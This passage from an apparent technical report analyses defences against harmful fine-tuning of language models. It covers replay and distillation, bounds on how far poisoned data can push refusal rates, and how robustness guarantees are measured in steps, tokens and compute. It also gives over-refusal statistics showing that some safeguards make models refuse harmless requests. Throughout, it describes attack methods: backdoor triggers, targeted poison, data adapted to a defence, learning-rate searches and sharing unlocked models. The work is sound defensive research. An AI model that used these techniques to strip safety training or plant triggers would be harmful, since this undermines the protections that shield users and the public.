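| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No safeguard | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
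| Plain replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| DER (distillation only) | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| DER++ (both) | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Distillation copies the old model, including its faults. Mistral complied with about half of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, and DER preserved most of that compliance. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, the old model had just undergone careful safety training, so it was worth copying. Plain replay teaches refusals regardless of what the old model did, and it makes the model refuse too many harmless requests. On Mistral, it raised the refusal rate for harmless but misleading requests from 13% to two thirds. Llama already refused most of those, so an easier set of harmless requests shows the effect more clearly. On that set, over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9% under replay but stayed at 4.5% under DER.

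Scores on the customer's tasks were almost the same in all four conditions. A provider who checked only these scores and attack success would conclude that plain replay has no downside. Including more harmless examples in the buffer helps somewhat. In two of the orders, an even split between harmful and harmless requests lowered Mistral's over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised attack success by 1 to 6 points.

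Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried all six orders of the three tasks, with DER++ and without a safeguard. Without one, Llama's final attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. Training on science questions raised it to only 10.4% when they came first, but the two orders that ended with them averaged 47.7%. DER++ kept Llama's rate between 0.8% and 2.1% in every order, and Mistral's between 6.2% and 8.8%. This is encouraging for providers whose customers chain several jobs together, because each job rehearses the original refusals rather than those of a model that earlier jobs have weakened. But none of the tasks was harmful, and an attacker could try many other tasks and sequences.

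The study also provides a good argument against using proxies for safety. It tracked the direction in a model's internal activity that attackers can remove to stop refusals. On Mistral, DER preserved this direction almost perfectly (a cosine similarity of 0.976 with the original) but left attack success at 46.7%. Plain replay rotated it much further, to a similarity of 0.718, but reduced attack success to 1.0%. Selecting between these two models by how well they preserved the direction would therefore have favored the less safe one.

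### How far the attacker can push a stored request

Suppose the same harmful request appears in training with a refusal and with a compliant answer. Let $a$ be the total weight of the refusals in the loss and $b$ that of the compliant answers. If the model refuses with probability $p$, the loss on this request is

$$-a\ln p - b\ln(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative $-a/p + b/(1-p)$ to zero gives

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

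Replay cannot do better than this on a request that appears with both answers, if training runs until the loss stops falling. A larger model or a better optimiser doesn't help, because the limit comes from the loss. If each answer were weighted by its number of examples, a model trained on 250 refusals and 500 harmful answers would refuse a third of the time, but DER's attack success rate in that situation was 2.3%.

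Part of the explanation is that both terms of the loss are averages, so the coefficient $\beta$ determines how much the buffer counts, whatever its size. If we treat all harmful requests as one request and let $q$ be the share of poison in the customer's data, plain replay has $a = \beta$ and $b = q$. With $\beta = 1$, the model would refuse 91% of the time at 10% poison, 77% at 30%, and 50% if all the customer's data were harmful. The attacker cannot push the refusal rate below 50% by adding examples, and a provider can raise this minimum to 91% by setting $\beta = 10$.

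The provider gets this weight by repeating the stored examples. Alssum and colleagues trained for three passes in batches of five, which is 3,000 steps on the mathematics data. If each step also draws five examples from the buffer of 250, the model trains on each stored refusal about 60 times and each harmful example three times. This repetition is also why the size of the buffer made little difference. Cutting the buffer to 50 examples raised attack success under DER only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

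DER has a further advantage, because its squared term can hold a stored request more firmly than a refusal label can. Suppose the safe model has log-odds of 7 on the request and the penalty is $\lambda(s-7)^2$, where $s$ are the current log-odds. The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to $s$ never exceeds $b$, while the gradient of the penalty keeps growing with the distance. They balance at the latest when

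$$7 - s = \frac{b}{2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and 10% poison, the log-odds fall by at most 0.05. Even if all the data were harmful, they would fall by no more than 0.5, and the model would still refuse 99.8% of the time. A provider has to check how the code scales this term. If the code averages the squared error over the 32,000 entries of Llama-2's vocabulary instead of summing it, the same $\lambda$ gives the term 1/32,000 of the weight.

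Weights alone cannot explain the results, though. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the data in roughly the proportion that should have given 67% compliance, but its attack success rate was 5.8%. The formula applies to a request that occurs with both answers. Here the stored requests came from one public dataset, the harmful ones from another and the test requests from three more, so the result depended on how each kind of example generalised to requests that the model had not seen in training. Maintaining the model's existing habit of refusing, as the stored refusals had to do, was easier than overturning it with harmful examples. Zheng and colleagues needed just ten refusals to restore the habit after it had disappeared completely. Rehearsal still requires enough safety examples, and it barely helped in the LoX experiments, which mixed three with 100 harmful ones.

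### Eight refusals against 300 harmful examples

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, which appeared in November 2026. They fine-tuned five code-capable models only on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. At each of the 600 updates, the provider also trained on eight stored harmful requests, each paired with the same two-sentence refusal. A distillation term kept the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer close to those of the original model.

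| Safeguard | Average attack success, harmful code requests |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| Distillation of the first word only | 71.9% |
| Distillation and replay of the first word | 61.7% |
| Replay of the whole refusal only | 43.3% |
| Distillation of the first word and replay of the whole refusal | 23.1% |

The original models had complied with 52.0% of these requests, so eight refusals were enough to leave the models safer than before the attack. Attack success also fell from 36.3% after the first pass over the harmful data to 23.1% after the second. This makes sense if the stored refusals carry a fixed weight at every step and need time to take effect.

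The difference between rehearsing the first word and the whole refusal matters for other defences. Tian and colleagues examined 32 requests for which one model, after harmful fine-tuning without a safeguard, had a more than 90% probability of starting with a refusal. In 22 cases it still gave harmful content. An opening such as "I'm sorry" is therefore a much less reliable sign of refusal after an attack than it normally is, which weakens the case for methods such as GuardSpace, whose exact guarantee covers only how an answer begins.

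Some results are hard to reconcile with the simple account of weights. Doubling the weight of the stored refusals should have helped, but on one model it raised attack success from 34.8% to 59.2%, and halving it raised the rate to 69.7%. Each setting was run with only one random seed, so it's difficult to say how much of this is noise. The unprotected models also refused 59% of harmless requests while answering 95% of the harmful ones, which raises doubts about the measurement. Even 23.1% is still a lot of harmful code. As in the experiments of Alssum and colleagues, the harmful data was a standard set that nobody had adapted to the defence.

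### Earlier attacks on continual learners

Researchers who study image classifiers have been tailoring poisoned data to continual-learning methods for some years. How useful their results are to a provider of language models depends on what they assumed about the attacker.

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, attacked EWC on a series of handwritten-digit tasks. They stamped a small grey square on 1% of the training images of the later tasks and gave those images a wrong label. Afterwards the network still recognised 98% of the digits from the first task, but accuracy fell to 69% when half of the test images carried the square. The attacker needs no access to the weights, but must be able to mark the images the network is later given. EWC helps the attacker because it protects everything the network has learned, including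 the false association.

It is a strong assumption that an attacker can mark the test images when someone else runs the image classifier. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted language model can normally add the trigger, because the same customer supplies the training data and writes the requests. The obedient persona attack of Qi and colleagues works in much this way, with a system prompt instead of the grey square.

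*False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) extended the attack to generative replay, which rehearses imitated data, using marks too faint for people to see. A fixed buffer of real refusals avoids one weakness of generative replay, because the attacker's data cannot change what the provider rehearses.

The attack by Abbasi and colleagues needs no mark at test time but does need the model's weights. They tested it against five methods that penalise changes to the weights, but not against replay. Images of the old tasks that the attacker reconstructed from the network worked about as well as the real ones, so an attacker who has the weights gains little from stealing the stored data. Another version of the attack also tried to keep accuracy high on the new task. It still caused 24.7 points of forgetting under EWC, but accuracy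 on the new task fell from 68.3% to 42.2%, which a victim who checked would notice.

### What an adaptive supplier of data could change

Adding more harmful examples is the least promising change, at least against a provider who averages the two losses separately. However much poison the customer sends, the derivation gives a lower bound on the refusal probability for requests stored in the buffer, but not for other requests. For a request that occurs only in the customer's data, $a$ is zero, so the refusal probability that minimises the loss is also zero. A large model can in principle minimise both losses by refusing every request in the buffer and complying with the rest.

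The similarity between training examples and new requests determines how closely real training approaches that outcome. A rough model is that each example influences a new request in proportion to how similar the two are. With $\beta = 1$ and 10% poison, the model refuses 91% of the time if the stored refusals and the harmful examples are equally similar to the request. If the harmful examples are 20 times as similar, it refuses 33% of the time. The fraudster wants only letters that deceive pensioners, and can concentrate all the harmful examples on those. An average over three broad sets of harmful requests would barely change as a result. Storing a few refusals of exactly this kind would counter this, but the provider would have to anticipate the need for them.

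If the customer trains the model to comply only under a condition that never occurs in the buffer, such as the persona's system prompt, the replay loss also stays low, so a provider who monitors that loss sees nothing wrong. LwF has a different weakness, because it compares the original and fine-tuned models only on requests the customer chooses.

The data also doesn't have to look harmful. Bach and colleagues trained a Qwen model on different fifths of Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% before training to 5.8% with the examples that had mid-sized gradients, 12.7% with a random selection, and 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients. The experiment tested only this one simple selection criterion, with no safeguard in place and no attempt to cause harm.

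There is still little published evidence on attacks adapted to rehearsal, but it supports the same conclusion. In *TrojanPraise* (2026), mixing a small number of refusals into the customer's data stopped an attack that had worked without them. Data adapted to that safeguard then brought the average attack success rate back to about 77.3%. DER with a large and varied buffer might have done better than this simple mixing. To find out, a provider has to give the defence to someone trying to break it, let them revise the data after each failure, and test the finished model on the requests the attacker cares about.

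## Choose the unit of the guarantee: steps, data or compute

Anyone who has downloaded a model can overwrite all of its weights, even with those of another model, so no change before release can guarantee that the model will never comply with harmful requests. A provider can at most guarantee that making it comply will take a certain amount of training, and must say whether it measures that amount in steps, data or compute. An attack can require a lot of one and very little of another.

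### The four immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lists four conditions that a defence should meet: resistance, stability, generalisation and trainability. Let $M_t$ and $M^*_t$ be the undefended and defended models after $t$ steps of training. Let $f$ measure harmfulness and $g$ general ability, and let $\phi$ be the highest harmfulness the defender accepts.

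Strong resistance means that no amount of harmful training crosses the threshold:

$$f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Weak resistance only requires that the crossing takes a long time. The paper writes this as $\max_t f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi$, which read literally is strong resistance again, but the text explains that the defender wants to maximise the number of steps before the crossing. If the defender promises at least $t_{\min}$ steps, the condition is

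$$\min\{t : f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harmful}}) > \phi\} \ge t_{\min}.$$

Stability means that the defence leaves the model about as useful as before on some reference data:

$$g(M^*_0, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_0, D_{\text{ref}}).$$

A defence must generalise because the defender doesn't have the attacker's examples. If it is built with a set of harmful examples $D_{\text{harm}}$, it must also resist training on a disjoint set $D'_{\text{harm}}$. The examples in $D'_{\text{harm}}$ may show the same kind of harm or, in a harder test, a different kind.

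Trainability means that honest users can still fine-tune the model on harmless data in about the same number of steps:

$$g(M^*_{t_1}, D_{\text{ok}}) \approx g(M_{t_2}, D_{\text{ok}}), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon.$$

The paper treats trainability as optional, but points out that without it honest users would have a reason to remove the defence themselves.

The paper suggests setting $\phi$ to the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. It also mentions a weaker threshold, which only requires the defended model to be less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but doesn't count meeting this threshold as a real defence.

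### Steps

Rosati and colleagues tested how much the number of steps depends on the learning rate. They attacked ten published defences, most of which try to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test used as a fairly harmless stand-in. The attack trained all the weights on 1,020 of the questions, six per step, for up to 510 steps. It stopped early if the model answered more than 60% of 255 other questions correctly, or if its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) doubled.

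The table shows the average number of steps to reach 60% for an undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three defended versions. RMU scrambles the model's internal states on dangerous text, GradDiff raises the loss on that text, and TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

| Learning rate | No defence | RMU | GradDiff | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 93 | Not in 510 | Not in 510 | Not in 510 |
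| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 30 | 40 | 223 | 126 |
| $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 20 | 33 | 90 | 76 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 20 | 30 | 70 | 66 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10 | 23 | 50 | 66 |

The number of steps TAR resists depends on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, $10^{-6}$, the model answered 30.7% of the questions correctly after 510 steps, barely more than the 29.0% it started with. At $10^{-5}$, it reached the target in about 66 steps, compared with 20 for the undefended model. A provider who had tested only $10^{-6}$ could have advertised resistance to 500 steps.

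Since the attacker chooses the learning rate, each model should be judged at the rate that breaks it fastest. At those rates, the attack takes 66 steps against TAR and 10 against the undefended model, so TAR makes it six or seven times as long. This ratio is approximate because Rosati and colleagues seem, from the step counts, to have checked accuracy only every ten steps. The attack on the undefended model also had less accuracy to gain, since that model already answered 48.2% correctly.

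The result also depends on the threshold. RMU kept the attack below the threshold for 510 steps at $10^{-6}$, but by then its model scored 55.8%, higher than the undefended model scored before any training. With that original score as the threshold, the attack would have succeeded.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses a single setting, 50 documents at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and claims only to rank the defences, not to measure how robust they are. This is reasonable, but even the ranking may depend on the setting. In the table, GradDiff outlasts TAR at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ but fails sooner at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, although individual runs varied so much that the reversal could be chance.

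Batch size, the number of examples in each step, can distort the count even more. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the largest attacks in earlier papers on dangerous biology. One ran for up to 3,000 steps with one example in each, and another for up to 500 steps with up to 128 examples in each. At those maximums, the second attack processes about 21 times as many examples in a sixth of the steps.

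The number of steps also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Rosati and colleagues used several optimisers to attack a model that had no further protection. With Sophia, the model reached 60% in about 36 steps. With Muon, it took about 316 steps at the best of three learning rates and did not reach 60% within 765 steps at the other two. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any of the models, including one that had never seen the material. The paper rightly concludes that a setting which recovers nothing from any model is not an effective attack and gives no evidence about robustness.

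Finally, the amount of compute in a step depends on the attack. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attacked models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a second model scores how harmful they are. On an 8-billion-parameter model, 100 steps of this took 1.83 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), the same as 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. A guarantee of 200 steps would therefore cover about five times as much compute against the reinforcement learning attack as against ordinary fine-tuning.

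### Data

Counting examples or tokens (words and pieces of words) removes the effect of batch size, but the number an attacker needs depends on what the examples contain. *Distance Is Not Enough* tested different mixtures of attack data on models that had undergone unlearning. Training on the forgotten examples recovered far more than training on indirect substitutes. A model could appear robust when the attacker had only unrelated data, yet return most of the forgotten content once the attacker added some of the original data. So a guarantee of "10,000 examples" means little unless the provider has tested the model against the most relevant examples an attacker could get.

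O'Brien and colleagues think that data could be a more serious obstacle than compute. They argue that an attacker who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and expertise to run thousands more at little extra cost. Good data is harder to get. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably need rarer expertise.

This argument is plausible for specialised knowledge, but I would not put much weight on the $200,000 figure. It covers writing test questions as well as collecting training text, and the biology text is mostly published papers, which anyone who registers can apply to download. A dataset also has to be collected only once, because after somebody shares it, other attackers can use it for free.

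Lack of data is hardly an obstacle to removing refusals, because ten examples were enough in the 2023 experiments. The reinforcement learning attack by Feng and colleagues reduces the need for data further by using harmful requests without harmful answers, so a provider cannot assume that an attacker must first find or write good answers.

A figure in tokens also depends on the loss chosen as the threshold. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters from scratch on web text with medical documents removed. For some models, they also added a step after every 50 training steps that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers, using the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest for each.

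For the largest models, this took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million with the additional steps. But on tests of medical knowledge, the model with the additional steps still scored below the model with filtering alone after about 16 million tokens. A guarantee based on those tests could have specified a very different number of tokens.

### Compute

Compute puts attacks with different batch sizes, amounts of data and model sizes on one scale. A common rule says that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to calculate the gradients:

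$$C \approx 6 N D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens processed. Data that the attacker uses three times counts three times.

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 250,000 tokens, in the form of 500 examples of 500 tokens each. One pass takes 500 steps with one example per step, 50 steps with ten, or 5 steps with a hundred. In every case the compute is

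$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (2.5 \times 10^5) = 1.2 \times 10^{16} \text{ operations}.$$

Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, 60 million times as many. We can convert operations into time using the average speed that O'Brien and colleagues measured during pretraining, which was 558 trillion operations per second on each of their H100 processors.

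| | Tokens processed | Operations | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack | 250,000 | $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 22 seconds |
| The attack with 20 settings tried | 5 million | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 7 minutes |
| The attack made 1,000 times as expensive | 250 million | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ | 6 hours |
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 360,000 hours |

A large multiple reported in a paper can still correspond to a small total. In the third row, the defence makes the attack a thousand times as expensive, but at an assumed price of $3 an hour the attacker still pays only $18. Similarly, the 2.09 million tokens in the experiment by Glarou and Jaggi are 20 times what filtering alone required, but on a model of that size they amount to only about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ operations.

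The conversion to time tends to give too low a figure, since small jobs rarely use a processor as efficiently as pretraining does. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which would take six hours at the pretraining speed, but they report 17 hours on two processors. A provider should therefore state GPU-hours as well as operations, and name the type of processor.

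Compute also leaves out failed attempts, unless somebody adds them. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, include them in their definition. The cost of adapting a protected model $g$ to a task $\mathcal T$, up to performance $p$, is

$$C_{\mathcal T}(g \to p) = \min_{\mathcal A} C(\mathcal A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{perf}_{\mathcal T}(\mathcal A(g)) \ge p,$$

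where $\mathcal A$ ranges over every strategy the attacker could carry out. If a strategy includes a search for the right learning rate, the cost of the search counts. They say that a defence has a locking factor $\kappa$ if this cost is at least $\kappa$ times that of adapting the unprotected model.

Going by the TAR results, an attacker who searched the five learning rates from lowest to highest would use about 844 steps, 13 times as many as one who went straight to $10^{-5}$. The difference reflects skill, which no unit of compute measures directly. It also disappears once the experiment is published, because later attackers can start at the learning rate that worked.

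Even a correct figure for one attack may overstate the resources most attackers need. Sakamoto and colleagues note that one attacker can unlock a model and distribute it to the others. The resources required for the attack then limit only the first person willing to share the unlocked model, since everyone else can download it.

### What it costs to get a harmful model another way

An attacker who finds a protected model too expensive to break can get a harmful model by other means. If the attacker could pretrain an equivalent model, or distil one from the protected model's outputs, no defence in the weights can hold them off. Sakamoto and colleagues say this explicitly and assume an attacker with much less compute than either would take. The practical value of any guarantee is therefore at most

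$$\min\{C_{\text{break}},\; C_{\text{pretrain}},\; C_{\text{distil}},\; C_{\text{other}}\},$$

where $C_{\text{break}}$ is the cost of breaking the protected model and $C_{\text{other}}$ is the cost of the cheapest remaining alternative.

For refusals, that alternative is far cheaper than pretraining. The attacker can take a base model, which has had no safety training, and teach it to follow instructions without including any refusals. Feng and colleagues collected the published costs of such instruction tuning:

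| Model | Training examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 940,000 | 500 H100-hours |
| InfinityInstruct, 7 billion | 1.5 million | 1,024 H100-hours |
| Orca, 13 billion | 5 million | 2,560 A100-hours |

Their own attacks on safety-trained models took between 1 and 1.83 hours on an H200. They conclude that instruction tuning from scratch takes about 270 to 1,400 times as much compute. The upper figure is probably too high, because the A100 is older and much slower than the H200, but the lower one is enough to set a rough ceiling on useful protection. In the example with the 22-second attack, a defence that multiplies the required compute by more than about 80,000 pushes the attack past 500 GPU-hours, and protection beyond that point adds nothing.

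The ceiling can be lower still if somebody else has released an equally capable model without the defence, because the attacker can fine-tune that one instead in about one GPU-hour. A provider whose model is one of many similar ones may truthfully guarantee 400 GPU-hours of resistance without increasing the compute needed to produce a harmful model. The guarantee is more useful if the model is clearly better than every unprotected alternative, or if most providers adopt the same defence.

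### Ten thousand steps, or 126

*Deep Ignorance* claims resistance to up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times what earlier defences withstood. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data, then trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of some 6,000 related to dangerous biology. The attack made two passes over 24,453 documents from the WMDP collection, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

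Rosati and colleagues included this filtered model in their sweep. It did not reach 60% within 510 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ it did so in about 126 steps. Those steps used roughly 760 questions, or 76,000 tokens if we assume 100 tokens per question. In the other experiment, the same model withstood 305 million tokens, about 4,000 times as many.

The learning rate probably isn't the main reason, because O'Brien and colleagues used one between these two. The attacks also used different data. O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on scientific text, while Rosati and colleagues trained it on questions from the test they used to evaluate it. Many of these questions have giveaways. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, and they excluded 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models could guess the answers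 without seeing the question. The sweep seems to have used the full set.

However, such tricks probably don't explain the whole result. The filtered model originally scored about 35% on the remaining questions. If training had taught it to answer all 405 guessable questions correctly and nothing else, it would have scored 55%, still short of the target. But the unfiltered model, which had read all the documents, scored only 53% on the full set. A filtered model that passes 60% after a few hundred questions has therefore presumably learned a good deal about the test as well as some biology.

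I think the two results are compatible. Training on scientific literature did not quickly restore what the filter had kept out, while training on the right questions quickly raised a test score. The figure of 10,000 steps applies only to the first kind of attack. Glarou and Jaggi's experiment gives another reason for caution, since their filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens to match an unfiltered one. But they measured loss on medical text, which may fall as soon as a model picks up the vocabulary and style.

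Even the full claim is modest when measured in compute. The attack took about 34 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the 15,632 GPU-hours that O'Brien and colleagues report for pretraining. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms.

Such a figure has two other limits. Filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, and none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with documents in the prompt. More importantly for refusals, filtering seems much better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preserving habits such as refusing. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked a smaller model whose training data another team had filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, it was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered version. They suggest that complying with a harmful request, unlike giving precise scientific facts, doesn't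 depend on a small set of documents that a filter can remove.

### What a complete guarantee states

A usable guarantee needs five parts:

- **Threshold:** the test, and the score at which the defence counts as broken.
- **Access:** what the attacker can change, and whether the attacker can add documents to the prompt.
- **Budget:** steps with their batch size, examples and tokens, operations, and GPU-hours on a named processor, including the search.
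- **Settings:** the learning rates, optimisers, kinds of data and kinds of training that the tester tried.
- **Capability retained:** how much general ability the model must keep for the attack to count.

The last part is necessary because an attacker wants a working model. In the sweep, a run that doubled perplexity counted as a success for the defence.

Here are the published results in this form. The token counts for the sweep again assume 100 tokens per question.

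| | TAR, tested by Rosati and colleagues | Filtered model, tested by Rosati and colleagues | Filtered model, tested by O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 60% on WMDP-Bio | 60% on WMDP-Bio | No single pass mark; two harder versions of the test |
| Access | All weights | All weights | All weights |
| Steps | 66, with 6 questions each | 126, with 6 questions each | Held for 10,000, with 16 passages each |
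| Tokens | 40,000 | 76,000 | Held for 305 million |
| Operations | $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{15}$ | Held for $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Settings | Five learning rates | Two learning rates | One learning rate, with full and adapter training |
| Capability retained | Perplexity less than doubled | Perplexity less than doubled | Does not arise if the attack fails |

A provider should also give the budget as a range if the test can't measure it more precisely. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures the compute needed to undo a filter, but scores the models only every 500 steps, so it reports recovery as an interval.

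For TAR, the statement would be roughly that an attacker who holds the weights, trains all of them with a standard optimiser and tries five learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ needs 60 to 70 steps of six questions each to pass 60% on WMDP-Bio without doubling the model's perplexity. The same attack on an undefended model takes at most about 10 steps. This is much less impressive than "resists 500 steps", but a reader can check it and compare it with results for other defences.

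This figure is still only the least that any tried attack needed, whereas the definition by Sakamoto and colleagues takes the minimum over every feasible strategy, including those nobody has thought of. A successful attack therefore proves that a certain amount of steps, data or compute is enough to break the defence, but a failed attack doesn't prove that more is needed. To guarantee a minimum, the provider needs a mathematical argument that also covers untried attacks.

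## Establish what can be proved against someone who holds the weights

The most developed theory of resistance in open weights is about convergence speed, meaning how quickly training approaches a solution. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues study how a provider can modify a model once, before release, so that training it on harmful data takes as many steps as possible. At its strongest settings, their defence stopped nearly every attack they ran, but they also prove that an informed attacker can undo it with fairly little effort.

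### Three ways to slow an attack

The speed of gradient descent depends on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose the gradient never changes by more than $L$ times the distance the weights move. This $L$ is called the smoothness constant, and it is at least as large as the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. A learning rate of $1/L$ makes steady progress, but one above $2/L$ can make training diverge, so a large $L$ forces the attacker to take small steps.

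Let $\theta_0$ be the released weights and $\theta_*$ a solution to the attacker's task. Ordinary gradient descent brings the length of the gradient down to $\epsilon$ within

$$k = \frac{L^2\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds momentum, brings the loss to within $\epsilon$ of its minimum after

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

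steps.

These formulas suggest that the provider could increase either the distance to a solution or the curvature. Rosati and colleagues also consider releasing the model in a bad local minimum that gradient descent cannot escape. They reject this because such minima are rare in large networks and very hard to find, and training with added noise can escape them. Increasing the distance is not promising either. Pretraining leaves a model close to good solutions for most tasks, and methods designed to push it further away have not worked, so the remaining option is to increase the curvature.

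### Steps that suffice and steps that are necessary

Both formulas give a number of steps after which the method is certain to have arrived, but it may arrive much sooner. Although the paper's appendix calls them lower bounds on $k$, its proof shows only that this many steps are enough. A defender needs to know that fewer steps would not be enough.

An example with two weights shows the difference. Let the attacker's loss be $\frac12(10{,}000\,x^2 + y^2)$, so that $L = 10{,}000$ and the solution is at $(0,0)$. Training stops when the gradient's norm is at most 0.01. If training starts at distance 1 from the solution, a trillion steps are enough according to the first formula.

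| Starting point | Learning rate | Steps actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| $x=1,\ y=0$ | 1/10,000 for both weights | 1 |
| $x=0,\ y=1$ | 1/10,000 for both weights | About 46,000 |
| $x=0,\ y=1$ | 1/10,000 for $x$ and 1 for $y$ | 1 |

The curvature is the same in all three rows, so high curvature alone doesn't make an attack slow. The second row is slow because the weights have to move in a flat direction while a steep one limits the learning rate. The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, is 10,000 here. Even a large condition number slows an attacker only if they start in the wrong place and use the same learning rate for every weight. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make part of this point in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, where they write that a slowly falling upper bound does not rule out rapid progress.

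Nesterov's method is known to be optimal in the sense that every method using gradients alone has some convex loss with this $L$ on which it needs roughly that many steps. This doesn't give the defender a lower bound on the attacker's steps, because the attacker is training one particular model, whose loss may be much easier.

### Raising the curvature without changing the outputs

Rosati and colleagues propose a defence called SpecDef, short for spectral deformation. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a number $\alpha$. Next to each of these layers, it adds a compensating layer that shrinks the same directions, so the model's outputs stay the same.

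The simplest case is a model that multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1. If the provider changes them to $a = 1{,}000$ and $b = 1/1{,}000$, their product is still 1. But a small change in $b$ now changes the output a thousand times as much, and with a squared loss the curvature in $b$ rises from 1 to a million. In a larger model, a learning rate low enough for weights like $b$ is far too low for most of the others.

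For a whole network, Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature is at least

$$\sigma(A)\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma(C)\,\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2,$$

where $\sigma_1(B)$ is the largest singular value of the chosen weight matrix, $A$ and $C$ describe the parts of the network around it, and the cosines measure how well they line up. Unless one of the other factors is zero, raising $\sigma_1(B)$ raises the curvature without limit. This is a true lower bound, but on curvature rather than on the number of training steps.

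The defence worked well in the experiments. Unlearning had suppressed a Llama-3.1-8B model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Without the defence, the model relearned enough to score 60% on WMDP-Bio in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$ in five randomly chosen layers, every run diverged within about 20 steps at all five learning rates, and accuracy stayed near 20%. Scores on general tests changed by at most a point, even with $\alpha$ at a billion. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds.

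Some optimisers estimate the curvature and adjust their steps to it (third row of the table), but these did not get around SpecDef either. All runs diverged at $\alpha = 1{,}000$ with Sophia, 10,000 with AdaHessian and 100,000 with Muon. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate only the curvature of each weight on its own, whereas in a small test network SpecDef's sharpest curvature came from interactions between layers.

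However, a multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. At Muon's best learning rate, the attack took an average of 316 steps without SpecDef and 140 with $\alpha = 1{,}000$, though individual runs varied a lot. The effect was stronger when Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the model to comply with harmful requests. At the lowest learning rate, this took about 293 steps on the undefended model. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, which had stopped every biology attack, at least one of the three runs succeeded within 20 steps. Only $\alpha = 1{,}000{,}000$ made all of these runs diverge. A provider who tuned $\alpha$ on biology questions could therefore make refusals easier to remove.

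The sweeps also stopped at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The argument for SpecDef is that an attacker who lowers the learning rate enough to avoid divergence makes updates too small to have any effect. Rosati and colleagues determine this limit by experiment, not by proof.

### What an informed attacker pays

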